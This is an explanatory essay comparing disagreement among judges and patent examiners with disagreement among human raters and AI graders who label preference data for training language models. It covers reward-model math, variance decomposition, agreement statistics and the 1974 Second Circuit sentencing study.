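# Disagreement on identical cases among judges and patent examiners, and what it shows about AI feedback labels

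## What do a judge's ruling and an AI feedback label have in common?

An adjudicator is a person or body that applies a general standard to particular cases, such as a judge who sets a sentence or a patent examiner who decides whether an invention differs enough from earlier ones to deserve protection. Two adjudicators with the same file often reach different results. AI companies pay people to compare the answers of a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) and use the comparisons to train and test the model. These people also often disagree about which answer is better.

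Suppose a user tells a chatbot about feeling tired and having trouble concentrating. One answer goes through the likely causes, including short sleep, anaemia and depression, and explains how to tell them apart. The other says little about causes and tells the user to see a doctor this week, since a blood test will settle more than a chat can. Two careful people can understand both answers correctly and still choose differently. One picks the first because she cares most that a medical answer be accurate and full. The other thinks a chatbot should send people to someone who can examine them, so he picks the second. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, work through a similar case with a third aim, keeping the patient calm. Three aims can be ranked in six ways, so even a short list of shared aims leaves plenty of room to disagree.

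### From a click to a trained model

The person making the choice is a rater, and the choice is a feedback label. Developers need these labels because a language model first learns only to continue text, which makes it a poor assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a large Llama model completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The output began correctly with George W. Bush, then moved on to internet gambling law and finally the rights of plant breeders.

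Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a common remedy, and Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks it into four steps. Raters first compare answers to the same prompt. Often they also mark how strongly they prefer one, on a scale that may or may not allow a tie, though developers commonly throw the strength away and keep only the direction. If several raters have judged the same pair, the developer then combines their votes, for instance by majority; any such merging of several judgments into one is aggregation. The resulting records are preference data. In the third step the developer uses them to train a reward model, typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. Finally the chatbot generates fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with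 a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. (Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and adjust the chatbot from the pairs themselves.)

In that last step, the reward model scores answers that no rater has seen, based on raters' choices between other answers. As Lambert points out, those choices were only relative, so the chosen answer may be wrong as long as the rejected one was worse.

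### One score for everybody

Most reward models rest on a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model. Write $r(x,A)$ for the score of answer $A$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a rater prefers $A$ to $B$ is then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

The probability that one answer is chosen over another depends only on the difference between their scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% for an answer that leads by one point, and about 88% for one that leads by two. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

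The Bradley-Terry formula includes the prompt and the two answers but not the rater. Suppose a hundred raters compare the tired user's two answers and sixty prefer the explanation. Fitted to that pair alone, the model gives the explanation a score higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.4. The difference would be the same whether all hundred raters were nearly undecided and leaned slightly towards the explanation, or sixty were certain it was better and forty were just as certain it was worse. Bradley-Terry suits the first case, because it assumes that each answer has one underlying strength and that the choices are noisy readings of it. In the second case, it still gives each answer a single score, even though the two groups of raters disagree. Taking a majority vote first makes this worse, because it removes the forty raters' preferences from the data before the reward model is trained.

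Keeping every vote does not fully solve the problem either. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained some reward models on majority labels and others on all the individual labels. Both kinds favoured one answer about as decisively on pairs where raters were divided as on pairs where they agreed.

### When an AI grader replaces the rater

Lambert estimates that a human label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a label from a language model costs less than a cent. So developers increasingly use an AI grader, a language model that scores or compares answers in place of a human rater. The grader receives the prompt, two answers marked A and B, and an instruction about what to look for. In early systems, the label was the letter the grader gave the higher probability. Now the grader usually generates some reasoning before its verdict. Developers still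 use human labels, but the mix of human and AI labels behind the newest models isn't public.

The instruction often contains written rules, and judging an answer against them is called rule-based evaluation. Some of these rules take the form of a constitution, a list of general principles such as a preference for what a wise and polite person would say. Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, a method that uses such a list to train a model. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes its two phases. In the first, a model answers harmful requests, a copy of it criticises each answer against one randomly drawn principle, and the original model revises the answer. After several rounds, the revised answers become training material. In the second, the model produces pairs of answers, a grader picks whichever better fits a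 randomly drawn principle, and the picks serve as preference data.

The random draw of a principle can change the label. If one draw picked a principle about accuracy and the next picked one about referring people to experts, the same grader could prefer a different one of the tired user's two answers each time, even if it read both principles correctly.

A specification, such as OpenAI's published Model Spec, is a fuller statement of how a developer intends its models to behave. A rubric is narrower, a checklist usually written for a single prompt. Lambert reproduces one for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibit. A grader can check the first item, that the answer contains exactly five artefacts, by counting. A later item, whether the language stimulates curiosity, requires judgment. According to *JudgmentBench* (2026), rubrics and pairwise preferences are now the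 two dominant kinds of feedback for training in areas where no program can check the answer.

Human raters get rules too. In work from 2022 that Coyne discusses, DeepMind asked its raters whether an answer had broken a particular rule, such as one against offering financial advice.

### Four things that disagreement can mean

The two raters at the start disagreed because they had different priorities. They could also have disagreed because one of them made a slip, such as pressing the wrong button or skimming past an error about anaemia in the first answer. A second look usually corrects such slips.

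Raters may also disagree because the prompt lacks a fact that both would have used. For example, if the prompt doesn't say whether the user has already seen a doctor, a rater who assumes they have will find the advice to see one useless, while a rater who assumes they haven't will find it sensible. The remedy is to add that fact to the prompt.

An unclear standard is a fault in the instructions. OpenAI told its early raters to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne observes that a rater could reasonably wonder whether to apply company policy, personal conviction or the community's view. Two raters with identical values could answer that question differently and give opposite labels.

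When people all have the facts, read the instructions the same way and make no mistakes, they disagree only because they weigh the aims differently. More care won't remove this value disagreement. More detailed instructions can, in a sense, by telling raters which aim to put first, but then whoever wrote the instructions has made the choice for them.

Other writers make similar distinctions. Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, sorted disagreements over offensive tweets into sloppiness, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) divides disagreement more simply into noise, which comes from mistakes and muddled guidelines, and signal, which comes from raters' own beliefs and experience. Real cases are harder to sort. About 40% of the tweets in Sandri and colleagues' study fell into more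 than one category, and two trained linguists who sorted the same tweets agreed only moderately on the reasons for the disagreements.

It is still worth trying to find the cause of a disagreement, because the obvious guess can be wrong. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes physicians' judgments of AI medical answers against written criteria. The physicians split on 13.4% of cases where the medicine was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain, although one would expect doctors to differ most where medicine is unsettled. They split on 28.0% of cases where the prompt left out context or was ambiguously phrased. However, these categories account for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest has no known explanation.

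### Bias, noise and the question of a right answer

Raters can also agree and all be wrong. If every rater is impressed by length, the labels will consistently favor a long answer with a mistake in it over a short correct one. This kind of shared error is called bias, while noise is the scatter among judgments. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy every morning is biased, and one whose reading changes from minute to minute is noisy. Averaging twenty readings reduces the noise but doesn't correct the bias. For the same reason, a high rate of agreement among raters is only weak evidence that they are right.

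Lambert offers a practitioner's rule of thumb that human labels are high in noise and low in bias, while AI labels are low in noise and high in bias. The rule will have exceptions, such as the bias people share towards longer answers, but the reasoning behind it is sound enough. Different people have different quirks, which partly cancel across a crowd, whereas a single AI grader applies the same quirks to every label it produces. One known example is a preference for its own answers over those of other models.

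Scatter in labels isn't always random. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) separates systematic variation from random variation. A rater who is consistently stricter about insults than other people shows systematic variation. That rater and one who wavers from day to day both add to the scatter across the whole pool, but only the strict rater's choices follow a pattern that a model could learn.

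Calling judgments biased or noisy assumes that there is a right answer. Whether there is one depends on the raters' role, and Coyne distinguishes three. Raters may extend the developer's own views to cases it has no time to judge; they may supply evidence, about facts or about what the public thinks; or they may have some authority of their own, as a representative sample of the people the system affects.

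The companies have given different answers. OpenAI's researchers wrote of their early work that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they tended to turn away candidates who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. The same year, Anthropic's researchers wrote of helpfulness and harmlessness that they "let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". A rater who disagrees with the researchers is wrong by definition under OpenAI's policy, but much less clearly wrong under Anthropic's. If Anthropic's raters really did have authority as representatives, a sixty-forty split among them would itself be the finding.

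### The judge and the rater

Judges and raters both have to apply general words to particular cases that the rules don't settle. No legislature foresees every case in which someone will have to decide what "reasonable care" requires, and nobody who wrote "be helpful" into an instruction had the tired user in mind. Discretion is the room a standard leaves to decide either way. Buyl and colleagues, who also measured it in two public datasets, argue that raters and AI graders have it much as judges do. They borrow the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's point that a rule either applies to a case or doesn't, whereas principles have weight and a decision-maker must balance them. A court does this when it weighs privacy against free speech, as does a rater who weighs giving an accurate answer against referring the user elsewhere. Both are also pulled between treating like cases alike and responding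 to the details of the case at hand.

He and colleagues extend the parallel to all of constitutional AI. Writing the principles resembles legislation, applying them to answers resembles adjudication, and the training that follows resembles enforcement.

A judge's ruling and a rater's label differ in what surrounds the decision. Judges commonly give reasons, the losing side can usually appeal, and in common-law countries such as the United States later courts follow earlier rulings. Courts there can also refuse to enforce a criminal statute that is too vague to guide anyone. A rater records only a click, nobody on the losing side knows there was a decision, and the next rater with a similar pair never learns what the last one chose. Constitutional AI also has no equivalent of a court that refuses to enforce a vague law, as He and colleagues complain, so a principle asking for the "most worthwhile"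 response can go straight into training.

The contrast between judges and raters is not absolute. OpenAI's researchers gave raters rough guidance by answering questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, and Anthropic's kept a similar channel for hard cases. Anthropic's early labelling screen also had space for notes. Many judicial decisions, meanwhile, come with only a line or two of reasons, and appeal courts leave many discretionary ones alone. Buyl and colleagues nonetheless compare current labelling practice to a kangaroo court. The comparison fits the missing reasons and the missing review, but it fits the stakes of a single decision less well, because a bad sentence falls entirely on one defendant, while a bad label is one among thousands and the others will mostly outweigh it.

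Other labels won't cancel out a tendency that many raters share, or one that a single AI grader repeats. The reward model learns the tendency and passes it on, all at once, to a chatbot that millions of people may use. Case law changes one case at a time, which gives other courts a chance to notice a mistake and correct it. A developer who finds a mistaken tendency in the labels has to identify which labels carried it and then retrain the model.

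## How can disagreement on the same case be measured?

In most trial courts one judge decides each case, so nobody learns how a colleague would have decided it. If Judge A gives burglars five years on average and Judge B gives four, A may be harsher or may have had more serious cases. To measure disagreement, researchers must either have two people judge the same case or infer what they can from decisions on different cases. They have five main methods, each with an equivalent in the labelling of AI answers.

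### Giving everyone the same files

The direct way to measure disagreement is to send the same case files to many judges, as Partridge and Eldridge (1974) did with some fifty federal judges in *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*. Because the judges all read the same files, differences between their sentences in a case can't come from differences between defendants. The researcher can see who disagreed with whom, on which case and by how much.

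Questionnaires don't let researchers observe real sentencing, though. Fischman (2014) reviews the usual objections in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*. Judges answering a questionnaire hear no lawyers, write no opinion and send nobody to prison. Some may refuse to take part if they expect the results to support a reform they dislike. The case files can also contain too little information. Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, gave 264 federal judges sixteen invented cases with seven facts in each, and acknowledged that the judges might have disagreed less if they had known more. Judges who fill the gaps with different guesses are in effect sentencing different defendants. Fischman considers sentencing councils more credible because their judges separately recommend a sentence for a real offender before discussing it.

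In labelling, the equivalent is to have several raters label the same batch of answers. The complaint about realism mostly doesn't apply here, because labelling an answer for a study is nearly the same task as labelling it for training, though raters may take more care if they know they are being compared. The same design works for AI graders. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) use language models to label business documents, and in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* they recommend giving the same texts to several models.

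### Level, pattern and occasion

Once several judges have sentenced the same cases, a researcher can split their disagreement into parts. The book *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, popularised three names for these parts, which strategy+business summarises in *How noisy is your company*. Level noise is variation in people's average responses, as when one judge is harsher than another across all bank robberies. Pattern noise is variation in how individuals respond to specific cases. Occasion noise is variation within one person, as when a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

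The three kinds fit into one model of a judgment:

$$\text{judgment} = \text{overall mean} + \text{case effect} + \text{adjudicator effect} + \text{adjudicator-by-case effect} + \text{occasion effect}$$

The case effect is the desirable part, because a worse crime should get a longer sentence. The adjudicator effect is how far a judge's average lies above or below the court's, and its variance measures level noise. The adjudicator-by-case effect is a judge's reaction to a particular case beyond the judge's general severity, and its variance measures pattern noise. If the parts are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the variance of the judgments.

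This arithmetic is much older than the book. Examiners have long used it on school essays under the name generalizability theory, which the Council of Europe's *Generalizability Theory* traces to a 1972 book by Lee Cronbach and three colleagues. Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, explains it with an imaginary writing test, in which the pupil stands in for the case. One component of the variance reflects how much the markers differ in average strictness, and another reflects how differently they rank the pupils.

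A small example shows why the split matters. Three judges each sentence the same two defendants, with these results in years:

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Case average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Case 2 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Judge's average | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 |

The overall mean is 5 years. Judge A's average equals it, B's is a year below and C's is a year above. The level variance is the average of the squared differences from the mean, (0 + 1 + 1)/3, or 0.67.

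Each judge's expected sentence is the one they would have given if only the case and their general severity mattered. The average sentence in case 1 is a year below the overall mean, so A's expected sentence there is 4 years, but A gave 2. In case 2, A's expected sentence is 6 years, but A gave 8. B's expected sentences are 3 and 5, and B gave 4 and 4. C's are 5 and 7, and C gave 6 and 6. The gaps for A, B and C are therefore −2, +1 and +1 in case 1, and +2, −1 and −1 in case 2. The pattern variance is the average of the six squared gaps, which is 12/6, or 2.0.

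The two add up to 2.67, which is also the variance of the sentences around each case's average. The judges' averages of 5, 4 and 6 years show only a quarter of this disagreement. Judge A, for example, has the middle average but gave the lightest sentence in case 1 and the heaviest in case 2.

These figures describe only six sentences, so they shouldn't be used to estimate how judges in general behave. An average over two cases still contains a good deal of pattern noise. Statisticians subtract an allowance for this noise, using formulas like those Brennan sets out, and here the subtraction would make the estimated level variance negative. Two cases are therefore too few to establish that these judges differ in general severity.

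In labelling, the balance between level and pattern noise depends on the task. When raters score answers one at a time, a strict rater gives everything lower scores, which is level noise. Strictness doesn't affect which of two answers a rater chooses, because a rater who dislikes both must still pick one. Disagreement in pairwise preference data is therefore almost all pattern and occasion noise.

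### Asking the same person again

Judge A may have given only two years in case 1 because A is always lenient with defendants like that one, or because A read the file on a good day. If each judge sees each case only once, both effects are included in the same gap of −2, and no calculation can separate them. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein use "pattern noise" in a wider sense that includes occasion noise, and an experiment without repeats can measure only that wider quantity.

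Distinguishing disagreement between people from one person's inconsistency requires having the same person judge the same case more than once. Clancy and colleagues illustrate this with invented figures for one case sentenced three times. Judge Y gives five years every time, while Judge Z gives four years, then six, then two. Y is consistent but may differ from other judges, whereas Z's own sentences vary.

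Their own survey asked each judge only once. Under the variance model, the total disparity it measured still includes occasion noise, though not as a separate component, because a judge's passing mood affects even a single sentence. It is therefore doubtful that the survey understated the true disparity by leaving this instability out, as they thought it probably did. The judges also dealt with all sixteen cases in one interview of about ninety minutes, so a bad mood during the interview would have looked like general severity.

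The main practical difficulty is that the judge may remember the case. A judge who recognises the file may repeat the earlier sentence to look consistent, but if the researcher waits long enough for the judge to forget it, the judge's considered views may have changed. Giving the same judge the same case twice also doesn't measure differences between people. Partridge and Eldridge excluded a judge's own inconsistency from their definition of disparity because they wanted to know whether a sentence depends on which judge the defendant gets.

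A developer can run this test by putting old items back in a rater's queue some weeks later. The test is easier with an AI grader, because a language model has no record of an earlier run unless someone supplies it. Camuffo and colleagues distinguish sampling the same model again with the same prompt from sampling it again with a reworded prompt. Only the first is a strict repeat. If the rewording changes the verdict, the grader may be unstable, or the two prompts may differ slightly in meaning.

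### What random assignment can show

Many courts assign cases to judges roughly at random. Over hundreds of cases, each judge gets about the same mix, so a large difference in how often they grant claims reflects the judges rather than the cases. Comparing these rates uses existing data on decisions with real consequences. But no two judges decide the same case, so the data are consistent with a wide range of disagreement rates. Fischman imagines two judges who each find for the plaintiff half the time. They might do so in exactly the same cases, in exactly opposite cases, or at random.

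It is possible to say exactly how wide the gap is. Suppose two adjudicators would grant shares $p$ and $q$ of the same set of cases, and let $b$ be the share that both would grant. The first alone would grant $p - b$ and the second alone $q - b$, so they disagree on a share

$$D = p + q - 2b$$

The overlap $b$ can't be larger than the smaller of $p$ and $q$. Putting that value in gives the least possible disagreement, $|p - q|$. At the other extreme the two overlap as little as they can. If $p + q$ is 1 or less, they needn't overlap at all, and $D$ reaches $p + q$. If it is more than 1, they must share at least $p + q - 1$, and $D$ can reach only $2 - p - q$. So

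$$|p - q| \le D \le \min(p + q,\; 2 - p - q)$$

With $p$ and $q$ both at one half, the disagreement can be anything from 0 to 100%.

Fischman tries this on two US Supreme Court justices, whose actual rate of disagreement can be looked up. Between 2000 and 2009, Clarence Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29% of the time and Ruth Bader Ginsburg 62%. Those rates alone imply that they disagreed in between 33% and 91% of cases, and the actual figure was 41%.

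Disagreement between two judges equals the lower bound only if they rank the cases in the same order and differ only in their threshold for approval. Economists call this monotonicity, and many studies assume it. Norris, who developed a way to separate judges' leniency from their consistency, describes the usual model as one in which a judge sees the strength of each claim perfectly and approves those above a personal threshold. Norris instead lets judges misperceive the strength, so two judges with the same threshold can still disagree. Evidence from panels of judges also counts against monotonicity. According to BI Norwegian Business School's *Are strict judges always strict?*, the generally stricter judge is the more lenient one in up to half of the cases where judges disagree. The difference in grant rates therefore usually understates disagreement, often by a lot.

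Even the lower bound can be alarmingly high. In a conference draft of the article, Fischman analyzed 2,593 asylum claims by Chinese applicants in New York in 2003. One judge granted 2% of claims and another granted 89%, and the other judges' grant rates were spread fairly evenly between those two. Two judges picked at random would have disagreed on at least 28.8% of the cases and at most 51.7%.

Fischman also asks what such a spread implies about the law. If two judges grant 10% and 60% of similar cases, they must disagree on at least half of them. In each of those cases, either one judge is wrong or the law allows either decision. The grant rates don't show which, but they limit the possible combinations of error and discretion, and both extremes are hard to accept. In the asylum data, the judges got at least 20% of claims wrong if every claim has one correct outcome, and at least 84% of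 claims could properly have gone either way if no judge ever erred.

Researchers can narrow the bounds by splitting the cases into types. Suppose half the claims are political and half are religious. One judge grants 80% of the political claims and 20% of the religious ones, and another does the reverse. Both grant 50% overall, so the lower bound on their disagreement is zero. But their rates differ by 60 points within each type, which raises the lower bound to 60%. In *Measuring how much judges matter for case outcomes*, Copus and Hübert (2025) likewise argue that standard estimates miss some disagreement, and they use machine learning to detect more of it. They estimate that at least 38% of cases in the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the western United States, could come out differently depending only on which panel of judges heard them.

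These comparisons depend on cases actually being assigned at random. Chilton and Levy (2015), in *Challenging the Randomness of Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals*, point out that researchers have largely taken random assignment for granted, and that courts can have practical reasons to depart from it. Cases can also drop out after assignment. Asylum applicants in Fischman's data were more likely to abandon or withdraw a claim when they were assigned a judge who seldom granted asylum. Leaving those claims out would have distorted the comparison, so Fischman counted them as failed claims.

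In labelling, the equivalent is a dataset with one label per item. For the price of five labels on each of 1,000 pairs of answers, a developer can get one label on each of 5,000. But such a dataset can't show whether raters disagree on an item, because no item has a second label to compare with the first. If the developer recorded who labelled each item and assigned the items at random, it can still calculate bounds on the rate of disagreement for labels such as "acceptable" and "harmful". For pairwise choices, counting how often each rater picks the first answer doesn't help. When the two answers appear in random order, every rater picks the first one about half the time whatever their taste, so the bounds run from 0 to 100%. It is more useful to count how often each rater picks the longer answer, or the more cautious one, since those rates can differ between raters.

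### Duplicates and panels

Sometimes two adjudicators decide the same matter as part of their normal work. For example, an inventor who wants protection in several countries files the same application at several patent offices, and each office decides independently. Researchers can then compare real decisions, with money at stake, on nearly the same case.

Applications filed for the same invention at different patent offices are only nearly identical cases. The offices may apply different law, the applicant may have changed the wording between filings, and an examiner who decides later may have read the earlier decision. Inventors are also more likely to pay for several filings when they think an invention is valuable, so duplicate applications aren't a representative sample of all applications. Before attributing a split between two offices to the examiners, a researcher has to rule out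 differences in the law and in the applications.

Preference datasets can contain duplicates too, since the same prompt and answers may be collected twice by accident, or two teams may label the same public set. Finding these duplicates and comparing their labels is an inexpensive way to measure disagreement in existing data, as long as both sets of raters had the same instructions.

Appeal courts offer something closer to a controlled comparison, because several judges vote on the same case. Researchers can compare their votes directly, as with Thomas and Ginsburg, and don't need bounds. However, Fischman warns that deliberation and a habit of seeking consensus can pull panel members' votes together, so a unanimous decision may hide a disagreement that one member thought not worth pursuing. Appealed cases may also differ from other cases, and appeal judges may behave differently from trial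 judges. Many panels don't publish individual votes. *Inferring individual preferences from group decisions* addresses this with a model that uses the rotation of judges between panels. If outcomes shift when one member changes, that is evidence about the member.

Labelling teams reproduce most of these conditions when three or five raters vote on an answer. If the raters vote separately and the developer keeps every vote, the votes are better evidence of disagreement than most courts provide. If the raters discuss the hard items first or can see each other's choices, they may agree partly because they influenced each other. If the developer publishes only the majority label, outsiders can't tell how the raters split, just as they can't tell how judges split from an unsigned judgment.

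### Putting a number on agreement

When two raters have labelled the same items, the simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which their labels match. But raw agreement can be high just because one label is common. Two raters who call almost everything acceptable will agree on most items, even if neither has examined them.

Cohen's kappa adjusts for this. Let $P_o$ be the observed agreement, and $P_e$ the agreement to expect if each rater kept the same proportions of labels but assigned them without regard to the items. Then

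$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two pairs of raters each label 200 answers, with 85% raw agreement in each pair. Each rater in the first pair calls half the answers harmful, and each rater in the second calls a tenth harmful.

| | Labels split evenly | 90% acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters choose "harmful" | 85 | 5 |
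| Both choose "acceptable" | 85 | 165 |
| They choose differently | 30 | 30 |
| Raw agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.17 |

With an even split, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.50, and kappa is 0.35/0.50, or 0.70. When both raters put 90% in one category, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, and kappa is only 0.03/0.18, or about 0.17. The drop reflects how little the second pair agreed on which answers were harmful. Each rater found 20, and they had just 5 in common. A developer who wanted to find harmful answers would have good reason to worry, despite the 85% agreement.

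The same sensitivity makes kappa hard to compare across datasets, since it can change with the mix of items even when the raters are just as careful. Kappa also combines differences in how often raters flag answers with differences in how they rank them. If one rater flags 10% of answers and another flags 30%, they must disagree on at least 20%, by the bounds above. Their kappa then can't exceed 0.41, even if they rank every answer in the same order. It makes sense to publish the counts along with the coefficient.

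For pairwise preferences, chance agreement is close to 50% if the order of the answers is random and raters can't declare a tie. Kappa is then about twice the raw agreement minus one, so raters who agree on 75% of pairs have a kappa of about 0.5.

Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the disagreement observed within items, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if labels were drawn at random from the whole pool. For the two pairs of raters in the table, alpha is 0.70 and 0.17, the same as kappa. But alpha accepts any number of raters and allows missing labels, which suits projects where each rater sees only some of the items. It can also count large differences more heavily than small ones. For prison sentences in years, a common choice is the squared difference, so a gap between 2 and 8 years counts nine times as much as one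 between 4 and 6. Items with a single label contribute nothing to the observed disagreement, so alpha can't measure disagreement in a dataset made up entirely of such items.

The intraclass correlation, which is used for numerical scores, is the share of the total variance in the variance model that comes from differences between cases. In the sentencing example, the case averages are 4 and 6 years, so the case variance is 1.0. If we treat the six sentences as the whole population, the correlation is 1.0/(1.0 + 0.67 + 2.0), or 0.27. This means that little more than a quarter of the variation in sentences comes from differences between defendants.

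Another version of the intraclass correlation leaves level noise out of the denominator, which gives 1.0/3.0, or 0.33. It measures only how similarly the judges rank the cases. Brennan makes the same distinction between relative and absolute error. A marker's harshness may not matter for ranking pupils if the same marker reads every essay, but harshness matters a great deal for a pass mark or a prison sentence. Readers therefore need to know which version a paper used when it reports an intraclass correlation.

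### Should anyone call it noise?

The variance model measures disagreement without assuming that it is bad. Harvard Law School's *Noise*, a summary of the book, defines noise as "variability in judgments that should be identical", so calling disagreement "noise" assumes that the judgments should have matched.

The argument for calling disagreement "noise" is strong where a true answer exists. Error, measured as the average squared distance from the truth, equals the square of the bias plus the variance of the judgments. Suppose the right price for an insurance policy is 100 and three underwriters quote 100, 120 and 140. Their average squared error is 667, made up of 400 from bias (the average quote is 20 too high) and 267 from noise. If all three quoted 120, the error would fall to 400, even though nobody would be right. So an insurer can gain from making its underwriters agree without knowing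 the true price. Quotes that are too low and too high don't cancel out for the firm, since the low one loses money and the high one drives away a customer.

Prospect's review *Signal failure* (2021) criticises this step. It points out that Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein concede that the equation "does not apply to evaluative judgments", because those have no true value to measure error from. Sentencing, one of the book's main examples, seems to be such a judgment. The equation also treats errors in both directions as equally bad, which they often aren't. Overestimating the load a lift can carry may kill people, while underestimating it wastes money.

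The statistician Andrew Gelman has a different objection to the word "noise". In *Thinking fast, slow, and not at all* (2021), he prefers "variation" and points out that voters with the same facts choose different candidates without anyone calling it a defect. (Most of the post is about a mistake the book makes about correlation and causation, which doesn't affect the variance model, and Gelman says he isn't judging the whole book.) Kahneman's answer, in The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise*, is that diversity of opinion is often desirable and that "noise is the variability where you don't want it". This definition excludes the voters' disagreement, but it also means that somebody has to decide which variation is unwanted before measuring it.

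For sentencing, the book's conclusion still holds, but for different reasons. Even if no sentence is uniquely right, it seems unfair for one defendant to serve two years and an equally guilty one six because they were randomly assigned different judges. Fischman adds that people can't plan around law that depends on the judge. Fairness and predictability are reasons to want consistency, but a consistent court can still be wrong. Fischman imagines a court with two judges who decide every case wrongly in the same way. If a third judge who is always right joins them, disagreement rises while the error rate falls, so someone tracking only disagreement would conclude that the court had become worse.

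Whether the word fits AI feedback depends on which of Coyne's three roles the raters have, and the variance model can't determine that. Without repeat judgments, the model also can't show what causes a pattern. Judge A's sentences of two years in case 1 and eight in case 2 might reflect a considered view that violence deserves far more prison than theft, or they might reflect the time of day. Repeat judgments would distinguish between those explanations, but they wouldn't show whether the law allows A's considered view.

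## How far apart are judges on the same case, and why?

In the spring of 1974, fifty federal trial judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont sentenced the same defendants by post. The group included all 43 active district judges of the Second Circuit and seven senior, or semi-retired, ones. The judges started the experiment themselves to find out how they differed. Each week for six weeks, they received five presentence reports, in which a probation officer describes the crime and the offender's life. Partridge and Eldridge, who ran the study for the Federal Judicial Center, took the first twenty reports from real cases in the circuit and changed names and other identifying details. They excluded each judge from any case that judge had actually sentenced. The judges returned 1,442 of 1,465 forms, about half a year's sentencing for each judge.

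Case 1 concerned a union official over forty with three earlier convictions, found guilty at trial of loan-sharking and tax offences. One judge gave him three years in prison, and another gave him twenty years and a $65,000 fine. Disagreement was widespread, with at least twelve judges choosing fifteen years or more and at least twelve choosing eight years or less.

In Case 2, a bank robber in his early twenties had pleaded guilty, and the 48 sentences ranged from five to eighteen years. Of these, 33 were for exactly five, ten or fifteen years. The judges seem to have chosen from a few round numbers, so a small difference of opinion could add five years to the defendant's sentence.

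The judges also disagreed about whether to imprison people at all. In 16 of the 20 cases, some judges chose prison and others didn't. In the other four, everyone chose prison. The defendant in case 7 was a woman with a long heroin addiction and more than twenty convictions who had been caught with heroin again. Ten of 39 judges gave her the two-year maximum, and five gave her probation alone. Eight more wouldn't sentence her without further information.

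The 16 cases out of 20 that split over prison include any in which even one of the more than forty judges dissented. But in 12 of the cases at least six judges were on each side, so two judges picked at random would have disagreed about prison more than a fifth of the time.

Parole reduced the effect of some differences in sentence length. The union official's sentences ranged from three to twenty years, but he could first apply for parole after between one year and six years eight months, depending on the sentence. Parole did not reduce the disagreement over whether to imprison an offender at all, since even a short sentence meant going to prison, while probation did not.

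### Would real defendants have made a difference?

These sentences were never carried out, and the judges sentenced a "paper defendant" they never met. Partridge and Eldridge accept that not meeting him must have changed some individual sentences. But they see little reason to think that meeting him would bring the harsh and lenient judges closer together, because a man who makes a good impression will tend to get a lighter sentence from every judge.

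The researchers worried more that the sentences had no real consequences. A judge may think less carefully when no one will suffer, and a few of the sentences were unlawful, which suggests that some judges did. A tough judge could also be harsher without hurting a defendant's family, and a lenient one could try probation without risking new victims. These effects would make the experiment exaggerate how much judges disagree.

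Partridge and Eldridge reasoned that such carelessness should matter less where a judge had seen many similar cases. So they looked separately at eight cases involving common offences, and then dropped every judge with less than five years' service. The spread hardly changed. They also pointed out that the experiment understated disagreement in one respect, because all the judges read the same report, whereas in practice two probation officers may describe similar facts quite differently. They concluded that the experiment was a "reasonably good approximation" of what happened in court.

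That check is indirect, because it never compares a sentence given on paper with one given in court. A Polish judicial exam comes closer to settling the matter. Uhl and Pickett (2025), in *Noise in judicial decision-making*, examined the answers of 232 judicial candidates who all sentenced the same defendant from a court file of over 100 pages. Uhl dismisses answers to short hypothetical cases as "cheap talk", but that criticism doesn't fit this exam, because the candidates had 390 minutes and had to justify the sentence at length, and their careers depended on the result.

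The candidates still disagreed. According to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, where Uhl is a doctoral student, 54% chose a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine. At those rates, two candidates picked at random would have chosen different kinds of punishment about 61% of the time. Even candidates who chose the same kind often disagreed on the amount, with prison terms ranging from a few months to several years.

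These were candidates, not sitting judges. Each sentenced only one defendant, so we can't separate a candidate's general severity from a reaction to this case. The complaint about low stakes doesn't apply, though, because the candidates were taking an exam. If anything, I expect an exam to push people towards the conventional answer.

 

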